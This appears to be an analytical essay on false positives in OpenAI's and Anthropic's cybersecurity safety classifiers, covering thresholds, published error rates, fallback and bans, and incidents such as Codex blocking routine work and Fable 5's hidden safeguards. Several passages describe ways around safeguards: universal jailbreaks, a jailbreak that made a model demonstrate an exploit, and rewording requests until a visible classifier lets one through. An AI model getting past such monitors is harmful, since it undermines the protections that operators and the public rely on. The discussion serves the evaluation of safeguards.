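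*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, an article by Vaughan on a blog about Codex, summarises the complaints in issues 20234, 21568, 22988, 28015, 37161 and 37854, among others. Issue 20234 concerns a cybersecurity warning on "benign software development prompts". The user who filed issue 28015 complained that the check repeatedly blocked routine maintenance of a code repository. According to Vaughan, users blamed a number of common programming terms. Vaughan's table adds a plausible reason why each term might look suspicious.

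| Reported term | Ordinary meaning | Possible link to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| "secrets", "GCP Secret Manager" | Passwords and keys that a program needs, and a Google service for storing them | Stealing login details |
| "token", "PAT" | A code that proves who a user or program is; a PAT is a personal access token | Getting into a system as someone else |
| "sync" | Keeping two sets of files identical | Copying data out of a system |
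| "vulnerability" | A flaw that someone needs to fix | Finding a flaw to exploit |
| "fuzz" | Feeding a program random input to see whether it crashes | Searching for unknown flaws |
| "scan" | Checking code or machines for problems | Looking for machines to attack |

These are users' guesses about the cause, since they could see their prompts and the warning but not which classifier was triggered or why. OpenAI describes its classifiers as models that assess content, and has not described a list of forbidden words. A word such as "token" therefore probably makes a flag more likely but isn't enough to cause one. If it were, a large share of programmers would see the warning every day.

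The complaints also can't show how common the problem is. People whose sessions run smoothly have no reason to file an issue, and some of those who complain may have left out a part of the session that looked worse. OpenAI expects its safeguards to affect only a small portion of API traffic. Still, the issues describe similar problems, and Vaughan reports that an OpenAI engineer confirmed in a reply to issue 20234 that such reports help train the classifier.

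Users also complained that a flag carried over into unrelated sessions and that logging out did not remove it. OpenAI's help page suggests this is intended, because the additional checks apply to the account and can cover requests on any subject. Vaughan wrote that a single trigger could affect later conversations, while OpenAI referred to a high volume of risky requests. Earlier flags that users missed may explain the difference, or some of the complaints may concern an older version of the system.

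A software update caused another kind of mistake. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, reported that version 0.144.0 of Codex CLI, released on 9 July, treated an ordinary "git push" to a private repository as an attempt to steal data. Programmers use this command, often many times a day, to send their changes to a shared copy of the code. Vaughan traced the error to a change in the prompting of Guardian, a safety component of Codex. A push sends data off the programmer's computer, as a theft does, so a checker has to determine where the data is going and whether the user is allowed to send it there.

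Such mistakes may become more common as people give agents longer tasks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might wrongly interrupt long-running agent tasks. An agent that works for hours can run many commands, and the monitors could wrongly flag any of them.

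## Setting the threshold between missed attacks and false alarms

These classifiers usually score how dangerous a message or account looks. The company picks a threshold, and the system acts on anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attackers but flags more innocent users. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but changing the threshold only trades one for the other.

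Attackers are probably a tiny share of any AI company's customers. This makes the trade much harsher than a classifier's headline accuracy would suggest.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The calculation uses four rates. Applied to accounts, they are:

- Base rate (b): the share of all accounts that are malicious.
- Recall (r): the share of malicious accounts that the system flags.
- False-positive rate (f): the share of innocent accounts that the system flags.
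- Precision (p): the share of flagged accounts that are malicious.

Recall and the false-positive rate describe the classifier, and a company can estimate them by testing it on examples that experts have labelled. Precision also depends on how common attackers are. Among N accounts, bN are malicious, and the system flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are innocent, and the system flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

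p = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts belong to attackers, and that its system has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 attackers and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 innocent accounts, or about 1,000. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct, so precision is about 8%, and a reviewer would open about eleven innocent accounts for every attacker's. These numbers are invented, but most flags will be wrong whenever attackers are rare enough.

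A 0.1% false-positive rate means that 0.1% of innocent accounts are flagged, not that 99.9% of flags are correct. Innocent accounts outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to 1, so most flags would be false.

Catching every attacker would raise precision in this example only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. The base rate matters just as much, as the same classifier shows when attackers are rarer or more common:

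| Malicious accounts per million | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

This is a good reason to check content in stages. OpenAI's quick topical classifier removes most content unrelated to cybersecurity, so harmful requests make up a larger share of what reaches the safety reasoner. Checking in stages loses some recall, because the reasoner can't catch anything the topical classifier has filtered out. If the topical classifier passed on 90% of harmful content and the reasoner caught 90% of that, together they would catch 81%. The real loss may be smaller, because OpenAI set its 90% minimum for cybersecurity content in general, and an outright attack is probably easier to recognise as cybersecurity than a vague question about passwords.

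The threshold determines which combination of recall and false positives a company gets. Three possible settings for the same million accounts, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
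| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 30 more attackers and flags 900 more innocent users, or 30 for each additional attacker. Lowering it from medium to low catches 9 more attackers and flags 9,000 more innocent users, or 1,000 for each additional attacker. Real classifiers also tend to flag more innocent users per additional attacker as the threshold drops, because the last few attackers look much like innocent users.

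### False flags over hundreds of requests

A low error rate per request can still affect many heavy users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, a user who sends 500 harmless requests has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of at least one false flag. A programmer who leaves an agent running on long tasks could reach 500 requests fairly quickly.

The errors aren't independent, because each person's requests tend to be similar. Someone who maintains a password manager will constantly mention passwords, tokens and secrets, and a classifier that misreads one of those requests will probably misread the next. In an extreme case, 1% of users might do work that triggers a false flag on one request in ten, while nobody else ever triggers one. The average rate is still 0.1%, but after 500 requests each, only 1% of users have had a false flag, compared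 with 39% if errors were independent, and those users have had about 50 each. The real pattern is presumably somewhere between these cases, so the typical programmer gets fewer false flags than independence would predict, and people whose work resembles an attack get many more.

This also affects how much a company can learn from repeated flags. Each independent flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by r/f. In the earlier example, r/f is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900, so one flag raises the odds from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 11, which matches the 8% precision. A second, independent flag would raise them to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the same harmless habit caused both flags, though, the odds would stay close to 1 to 11.

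An account with ten strikes may belong to a persistent attacker or to someone who maintains a password manager, and the strike count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Missed attacks are also correlated. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, for jailbreaks that worked on six forbidden requests. The red-teamers found six prompts that each worked on all six requests. An attacker with such a prompt does not face an independent chance of detection with each message, so applying the monitor's recall as if they did would overstate its chance of catching a long campaign.

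### OpenAI's published error rates

The fullest public figures for a cybersecurity monitor are probably those OpenAI released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI tested the safety reasoner on difficult examples, which were either successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed or cases near the boundary between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example by hand. OpenAI published recall and precision, and the other rows below are calculated from those two figures.

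| | User prompts | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Precision | 37.1% | 24.1% |
| Caught, per 100 harmful items | 78 | 89 |
| Missed, per 100 harmful items | 22 | 11 |
| False alarms, per 100 harmful items | 132 | 280 |

For prompts, the 77.8 correct flags make up 37.1% of all flags, so the monitor raised about 210 flags, of which about 132 were false alarms. The same calculation for responses gives about 368 flags and 280 false alarms. The monitor caught more of the harmful responses than of the harmful prompts but raised over twice as many false alarms. A lower threshold would have this effect, though the examples may also have differed in how hard they were to classify.

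OpenAI chose this balance on purpose, preferring high recall even at the expense of precision.

"Harmful" in the table covers high-risk dual use as well as harmful actions. If a penetration tester with a signed contract asks for a complex exploit, flagging the request is correct under OpenAI's definition, even though the tester has done nothing wrong. So if the test had included many such testers, the share of flagged prompts that came from malicious people would be lower than 37%.

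None of these are the rates customers would experience in ordinary use. Recall is probably higher in production, because OpenAI filled part of the test with attacks its monitor had already missed. Precision could be higher, because ordinary requests are easier to recognise as harmless than borderline ones, or lower, because harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic.

The false-positive rate is missing too, and readers can't calculate it from recall and precision without knowing how many harmless prompts the test contained. Depending on that number, the published figures could describe a monitor that is nearly useless on harmless prompts or one that is fairly good. The monitor raised 132 false alarms for every 100 harmful prompts, so the test must have contained at least that many harmless ones. At that minimum, the monitor would have flagged every harmless prompt. With 900 harmless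 prompts per 100 harmful ones, the false-positive rate would be about 15%, and with 9,900 it would be about 1.3%.

Before the release, expert labellers also confirmed the 132 misses that outside testers had found at OpenAI's policy boundary. The table happens to show the same number of false alarms. The misses don't give an error rate, because the testers were looking for failures and OpenAI did not publish how many harmful attempts the monitor had stopped. The testers found about one confirmed miss for every 16 hours of searching, which gives some indication of the effort involved. OpenAI planned to fix the gaps and use the examples in later tests of the monitor.

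### Figures for newer models

For GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI reported recall of 80.6% for its cybersecurity monitoring overall, with 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on responses. It didn't report precision with these figures. Recall on prompts and responses was lower than in February, but this doesn't mean the monitor got worse, because OpenAI was now measuring the whole system, including the topical stage. It also used a different test, built from borderline production traffic, cases from its own investigators and synthetic examples. OpenAI considered the reasoning monitor about as good as GPT-5.5's.

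The overall figure is higher than the figures for prompts and responses, so OpenAI presumably counted a conversation as caught if the monitor flagged either one. If the misses had been independent, checking both would have caught about 95%. The actual gain over checking responses alone was less than one percentage point, which suggests that a request worded well enough to get past the monitor usually produces a response that does too. The biology monitor had higher overall recall, at 94.8%.

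OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Blocking more doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards are more accurate. A system that already stopped more than a tenth of some activity can't stop ten times as much of it, so OpenAI had probably widened what it blocks as well as detecting more of it. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could inconvenience harmless users and gave them an easy way to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

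GPT-6 Astra's system card compares block rates for the model in Codex and in dots, a set of always-on agents launched in late September. OpenAI tested both products on a range of defensive security work, some of it reserved for verified defenders. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming requests in both. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% of requests in dots and 85% in Codex. These rates resemble recall, since OpenAI means to block such work for ordinary users. Because the test requests were defensive, the rates also show how often an unverified defender can expect to be blocked.

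OpenAI published more informative figures for biology, where SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, measured both kinds of error on the same system. OpenAI reported that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. Readers need both rates to judge whether the higher recall justified the extra false alarms.

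### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic is unusually open about setting its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls the blocked but mostly harmless requests the safety margin. The margin includes much of the low-risk dual-use category and some ordinary programming.

Suppose a perfect judge would score every request from 0 for harmless to 100 for catastrophic, and that real danger starts at 70. A classifier that blocked everything above 70 would let through dangerous requests that it mistakenly scored just below 70. If Anthropic sets the threshold at 40, the classifier can underestimate a request by up to 30 points and still stop everything dangerous. However, it will also block programmers whose requests fall between 40 and 70, even when it scores those requests correctly.

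The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak makes a request look 15 points safer than it is. With the threshold at 70, an attacker could use it to get help with a request that should score 80, because the classifier would score it 65. With the threshold at 40, the classifier would still block that request. The jailbreak would work only on requests that should score between 40 and 55, which aren't dangerous. Anthropic expects many jailbreaks to be of this minor kind. It worries more about narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and most about universal jailbreaks. A wide margin offers little protection against a prompt that hides the danger completely.

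Anthropic can adjust the size of the margin, and it made Fable 5's larger than any earlier model's. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users and accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

Early tests of missed attacks were encouraging. Anthropic reported that one outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A score of zero is more reassuring when there are more attempts, since a system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Single messages are also easier to judge than long tasks that become dangerous gradually.

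The margin makes the term "false positive" slightly ambiguous. If someone asks Fable 5 to debug harmless code and the classifier blocks the request, the classifier may be working as Anthropic intended. Such deliberate blocks count as errors only if the error rate is measured against actual harm rather than Anthropic's chosen threshold. Users care about the rate measured against actual harm, and Anthropic also describes blocks on benign prompts as false positives.

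### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon reported a technique that got Fable 5 to find flaws and demonstrate an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended them the same day. Anthropic has confirmed that the government caused the suspension.

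The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes Amazon's method as a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic agreed that the method bypassed them but considered the case borderline, since weaker models could find the same flaws. On the invented scale, the method had unlocked requests in the 40s or 50s. If that is right, the margin had worked as intended, and the government had reacted to a bypass of a threshold that Anthropic had deliberately set well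 below the dangerous level. Nobody outside the company could easily have known this at the time, because Anthropic did not explain the margin in detail until the end of June.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure measures recall on a single known technique, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's recall on a varied set of difficult examples. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. "Strong" here refers to stopping attacks, and such safeguards can still interrupt a lot of harmless work.

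The new classifier made that problem worse. Anthropic said the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much. This increase came on top of the large margin Anthropic had already set for the June launch, so programmers who found Fable 5 more restrictive in July than in June were probably right.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" measures

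When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it stated that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is the share of all sessions in which a classifier triggered, whether or not the classifier was right. It is not the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent sessions that triggered a classifier, and it does not show that the classifiers are right 95% of the time.

The figure sets a rough upper limit on false alarms. If classifiers triggered in fewer than 50 of every 1,000 sessions, and nearly all sessions were innocent, then they wrongly interrupted less than about 5% of the innocent ones. The true rate could be anywhere between almost zero and that limit. The figure doesn't measure missed attacks, because a session in which the classifiers overlooked an attacker is counted as one that ran normally.

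The figure also covers classifiers for biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), as well as cybersecurity. Anthropic had decided for the time being to send most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a student's harmless question about cells could easily count as a trigger. The cybersecurity classifiers therefore interrupted at most the total share of sessions, and may have interrupted a much smaller share.

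A rate per session is hard to compare with a rate per request because a session can contain one request or hundreds. If every session had 100 requests and triggers were independent, a 5% chance per session would correspond to about 0.05% per request. The average also doesn't show how much users differ, since a security analyst may see a trigger every day and someone who uses Fable 5 to write letters may never see one.

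Finally, the figure comes from early data in June, before the new classifier increased false alarms on coding. Anthropic later expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. That estimate also measures only how often the classifiers intervene, so readers can't tell from it how many of the remaining interventions would be mistakes.

### When a flag justifies acting

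Even perfect knowledge of the error rates would not tell a company where to put the threshold. It also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Let C_false be the cost of acting against an innocent user and C_miss the cost of leaving a real attacker alone, meaning the harm that the action would have prevented. If the probability of misuse is q, acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of q × C_miss. The company should act when doing nothing costs more:

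q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_false

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an attacker is as bad as acting against an innocent user, the company should act only when misuse is more likely than not. If missing an attacker is 99 times worse, a 1% chance of misuse is enough to justify acting, even though about 99 in 100 users flagged at that level would be innocent.

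The harm from missed attacks and from false alarms depends on what the company does to users it flags. If giving an innocent person one weaker answer counts as 1 unit of harm, giving an attacker a weaker answer might prevent 50 units. Banning an innocent person might do 200 units of harm, because it also stops them from using the AI for work unrelated to security.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Harm prevented if the user is an attacker | Act when the probability of misuse exceeds |
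|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback for one request | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Ban that prevents the same harm | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Ban that prevents six times as much harm | 200 | 300 | 40% |

With these numbers, a flag that is right 8% of the time is enough to justify a weaker answer but far from enough to justify a ban. Even at the high threshold in the earlier example, where 38% of flags were right, a ban would need more evidence.

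Fallback, the milder response, has the lower threshold because a ban increases the harm to innocent users by a larger factor than it increases the harm prevented. This won't always be true. If banning an attacker prevented 10,000 units of harm, 200 times as much as fallback does, both measures would have a threshold of 2%. Banning somebody in the middle of an attack on a hospital might well prevent that much harm. But banned attackers can return under new identities, which reduces the harm a ban prevents, and innocent users are less likely to try this.

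When a company considers lowering its threshold, it should look at the accounts that would be newly flagged, because precision is an average over all flagged users while the rule applies to each one separately. In the earlier example, going from high to medium flagged 30 more attackers and 900 more innocent users, so each newly flagged account had about a 3% chance of being malicious, just enough to justify fallback. Going from medium to low added 9 attackers and 9,000 innocent users, a chance of about 0.1% each, which is far too low. The company should stop near the medium setting, even though the average precision at the low setting, about 1%, makes the last step look better than it is.

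In the test that OpenAI published with GPT-5.3-Codex, the monitor raised about three false alarms for every harmful response it caught. If it performed the same way in real use, OpenAI could justify blocking every flagged response only if it believed that missing a harmful response was on average at least three times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That seems easy to defend for serious cyberattacks. If only 8% of flagged responses were harmful, the ratio would have to be at least 11 to 1, and at 1% it would have to be about 100 to 1.

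Nobody knows C_miss very well. Most missed misuse probably does little harm, while a few cases could be disastrous. If one analyst thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 1,000 times as bad, their thresholds will be about 9% and 0.1%. Better error rates won't resolve that disagreement. C_miss is also smaller when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, which supports Anthropic's decision to worry less about flaws that other models can already find.

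A false alarm can harm some users more than others, even when they use the same model. GPT-6 Astra's second monitor, which looks for unauthorised actions by the model, can pause a conversation. In some products, OpenAI lets the user read an explanation and decide whether to continue, but nobody can resume an API conversation once the monitor has stopped it. The same mistake might delay one user by a minute and make another lose a whole day's automated work. If the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, the monitor should need stronger evidence before stopping work that can't resume, unless the harm it might prevent is also greater.

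The probability of misuse also varies between users, which is the best argument for the stricter refusals that OpenAI trained into Astra for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose attackers make a dual-use request ten times as often as innocent users do. For an ordinary user, with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the request raises the chance of misuse to about 0.1%, and the model should answer. For an already flagged user, with prior odds of 1 to 11, the same request raises it to about 47%, and a refusal is reasonable. This reasoning fails if the earlier flag and the new request have the same innocent cause. A security researcher flagged for doing security work will keep making similar requests, and the system may count each one as further evidence of an attack.

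## Choosing what happens after a flag

A flag that is right 8% of the time may justify a weaker answer but not a ban, so a company needs responses of different severity. OpenAI and Anthropic between them use at least seven, listed here roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What an innocent user loses | What an attacker loses | Where companies use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | Some details, or the end of an answer that stops midway | The most dangerous details, but nothing already sent | Both companies' APIs, when a classifier triggers midway |
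| Refusal | One answer, and the time spent rewording | One attempt | Both companies |
| Fallback | Quality, often for the rest of the conversation | Whatever the stronger model could have added | Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 and their successors; GPT-5.3-Codex in February |
| Warning | Peace of mind | Nothing yet | OpenAI, by email |
| Temporary loss of a model | The best model, for days | The same, unless the attacker has another account | OpenAI's API |
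| Suspension | All work on the account while it lasts | The account while it lasts | OpenAI |
| Ban | All work on the account, for good | The account, and the cost of setting up another | OpenAI |

Falling back to another model can be better for the user than refusing. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's argument that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". But a fallback can last much longer than a refusal, which affects only one message.

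### Partial answers, refusals and fallback

A model may deliberately give a partial answer, such as explaining a flaw but leaving out the attack. If OpenAI's systems withhold an answer, the company advises the user to request something similar, by asking for a defensive result and omitting any exploit details they don't need. A programmer who only wants to fix the flaw loses little without the attack, but a tester who has to prove that the flaw is real needs it.

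Other answers stop midway because a classifier triggers while the model is writing. Anthropic warned developers in its May 2026 guide, *Streaming refusals*, that the text would end without explanation, so they had to write their own message to the user. They also had to remove or reword the request, or Claude would keep refusing. Anthropic tells developers to discard whatever arrived before the block. Most will, since half a program rarely works, but an attacker can keep the partial answer. Checking more of the answer before sending any of it would prevent this, but it would make everyone wait.

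A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate classifier. Anthropic labels both as refusals in its API and adds a category, such as "cyber", when a classifier was responsible. An innocent user may be able to resolve a refusal by the model by explaining their purpose more clearly, but this may not help with a classifier that reacted to something the user never wrote. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. An analyst could therefore trigger a block by asking a harmless question about a folder that contains malware.

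With fallback, the user still gets an answer, but from another model. Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests made to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, as it does for Fable 5, and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, which may cause another fallback because the original request is still part of the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. Claude then pauses at a flagged request, and they can edit it or send it to a weaker model themselves. API customers get a refusal unless they set up fallback in their own software.

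An attacker still gets help from Opus 4.8, within the limits of that model's own safeguards. Fallback removes only the extra help Fable would have given, as Anthropic intends: it designed Fable's safeguards to block "Mythos-level capabilities". The protection therefore depends on which model handles the flagged request. Fable now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, presumably because Opus 5 is almost as good as the restricted Mythos 5 at finding bugs.

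In the summer, OpenAI made switching to a less capable model optional. When an extra safety check slows down a request in Codex, the user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

A warning doesn't restrict the user's access, but it's hard to act on if it doesn't include a reason. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, horiyuko157 reported using Codex only to make ordinary web pages and an editor for them. The email cited "cyber abuse" but did not give enough information to identify the activity behind it. A reply suggested that some development work can look like misuse to an automated system. This is one user's report, and only OpenAI could check it against the activity. If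 it is accurate, the user could only guess how to avoid a second warning. An attacker probably knows what caused the warning, and can respond by changing methods or moving to another account before losing access.

The next step up is to suspend access to a model temporarily. OpenAI can do this for seven days in its API, though a customer can ask for access back sooner. A full suspension could take up half of a penetration tester's two-week contract, while an attacker with a spare account might lose only an hour.

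Suspensions and bans hurt an attacker most in the middle of a campaign, when the AI agent has already gathered information about the target that the attacker would have to rebuild elsewhere. At other times, a banned attacker mainly has to get a new identity, so bans work better if the company makes new accounts hard to get. The checks needed to do this also burden honest customers.

### The February 2026 rerouting

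OpenAI warned in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the launch post for its new coding model, that it might automatically route requests with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. But at first it did not notify users when it switched them to the older model.

In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber described working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of 12 February until it suddenly became much slower and felt very different. The subscriber read the logs and found that GPT-5.2 had completed a response at 20:41 UTC. The post links to issue 11561 on Codex's GitHub page, and the thread also contains a complaint that the rerouting had come back even though the account was verified.

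Without the logs, users could not easily tell whether a slow response came from a different model or a busy server. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether heavy demand at launch was the cause.

A bug, since fixed, apparently caused some of the flags by mistakenly marking users for cyber abuse. OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that forecast was about overall traffic and doesn't show how many people the bug affected or for how long.

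OpenAI then promised notices in every version of Codex. Its *Codex* documentation said that a test version of the command-line program already had them and that the other versions would get them within days.

The rerouting was also harsher than a fallback for a single request. OpenAI told affected users that they could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining its programme for verified defenders, so the restriction applied to their accounts. One forum user complained in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* that joining required government identification and a video selfie, on top of paying $2,400 a year. OpenAI recognised that the programme would not suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

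OpenAI's launch figures give a rough idea of what each kind of user lost:

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 77.3% | 62.2% | 15.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 77.6% | 67.7% | 9.9 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.8% | 55.6% | 1.2 |

A programmer who used Codex mainly from the command line may have lost as much as an attacker did, although points on different tests aren't directly comparable. The attacker may have lost even less than the table suggests, since GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on the professional-level puzzles in OpenAI's safety tests.

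### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic made Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible from the model's launch on 9 June 2026, but hid those covering frontier LLM development, meaning work on building the most advanced language models. The system card's examples of this work, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), were systems for the first stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

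These safeguards also differed from OpenAI's rerouting. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable itself still responded, but gave a deliberately weakened answer with no sign that it had been weakened. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The small share did little to calm critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". He was much more tolerant of the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, describing them in his newsletter, Interconnects, as frustrating and quite sensitive but within Anthropic's rights.

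Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by the user frb, reproduces the full statement. Anthropic said it would send flagged requests about LLM development to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology, and would give API customers a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

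Anthropic also explained in the statement why it had hidden the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could aim an invisible safeguard at a narrower set of requests, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It expected more false positives after the change, until it improved the classifiers.

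That forecast was about the safeguards on LLM development. In the same statement, Anthropic promised to make the cybersecurity and biology classifiers trigger less often on harmless requests. Cybersecurity users did get more false positives in July, but these came from the new classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon's report.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself for two reasons, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company's terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, and it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed making the restriction visible to users but would have preferred Anthropic to drop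 this category of refusals.

### Silent or announced measures

Anthropic's argument for weakening answers without telling the user has some force. Suppose one rewording in 20 gets past a classifier. If the company announces every block, an attacker can keep rewording the request and will know when a version works, after about 20 attempts on average. If the company quietly weakens its answers instead, the attacker has to work out whether each answer is any good.

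This advantage is probably small in cybersecurity, though, because an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, and may be able to find the model's name in a log, as the subscriber did in February.

Innocent users often have no such test. A programmer who asks for a security review may get one from a weaker model, read that it found no problems, and release the program. The difference can be large. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 crashed about twice as many open-source programs as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic silently switched the programmer from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, the programmer could release serious flaws while believing that the better model had looked for them. With a notice, the programmer would at least know to get a second review.

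Switching models without telling the user also makes a company's mistakes harder to find. Both companies ask users to report mistaken flags, and Anthropic uses the reports to tune its classifiers, but people can't report a switch they haven't noticed. Silent switches also make comparisons between models unreliable. One developer who replied to Anthropic's statement wrote that the switches had made it impossible to benchmark their own work.

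Announcing every measure has drawbacks too. Another user who replied to the statement would have to stop Opus, go back to the menu, select Fable and try again each time. And if Anthropic was right about false positives, innocent users had to accept more mistakes in return for being able to see them, though Anthropic did not say how many more. If a hidden mistake does ten times as much harm as a visible one, visibility is worthwhile as long as false positives rise less than tenfold.

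For cybersecurity, the argument for announcing a switch to a weaker model seems clearly stronger. A company can also announce the switch without revealing everything. Anthropic's API gives a broad category and a short explanation, so a programmer can tell that the answer came from a weaker model without an attacker learning which words to change.

### When one user's flag affects a whole organisation

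Suppose a company uses OpenAI's API to sell a coding assistant to 5,000 programmers, without setting up safety identifiers to tell them apart. One of them uses the assistant to plan a computer break-in, and the suspicious activity passes OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI may then cut off the whole organisation's access to the model, in which case requests from all 5,000 programmers would fail with the error code "cyber_policy".

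OpenAI mentions human review and warnings before it restricts a single user with an identifier, but not before it restricts an organisation without identifiers. These organisations may therefore have fewer safeguards against a mistaken restriction, even though it would affect more people.

Nearly all the harm in this example falls on people who did nothing wrong, while the attacker can sign up for a different coding assistant. A hostile user could also trigger the threshold on purpose to take a product offline.

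OpenAI still has a reasonable argument for the rule. The organisation might itself be the attacker, and without identifiers, OpenAI's only alternative is to leave the suspicious user's access open. The rule also gives customers a strong incentive to add identifiers, which takes a fairly small change to their software. But the 5,000 programmers had no say in whether to add them and may not know that the assistant runs on OpenAI's models.

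OpenAI applies these checks to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, so the customer could presumably limit the damage by setting up the assistant in advance to switch to a weaker model when it receives the error.

Anthropic's fallback system has much narrower effects. For about an hour after a fallback, its API sends requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model that answered. Other conversations in the same organisation still start with the stronger model.

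### Who pays for blocked requests

API customers pay for each token they send and each token the model writes. A token is a unit of text about as long as a short word. When a classifier blocks a request, somebody has to bear the cost of the tokens already processed.

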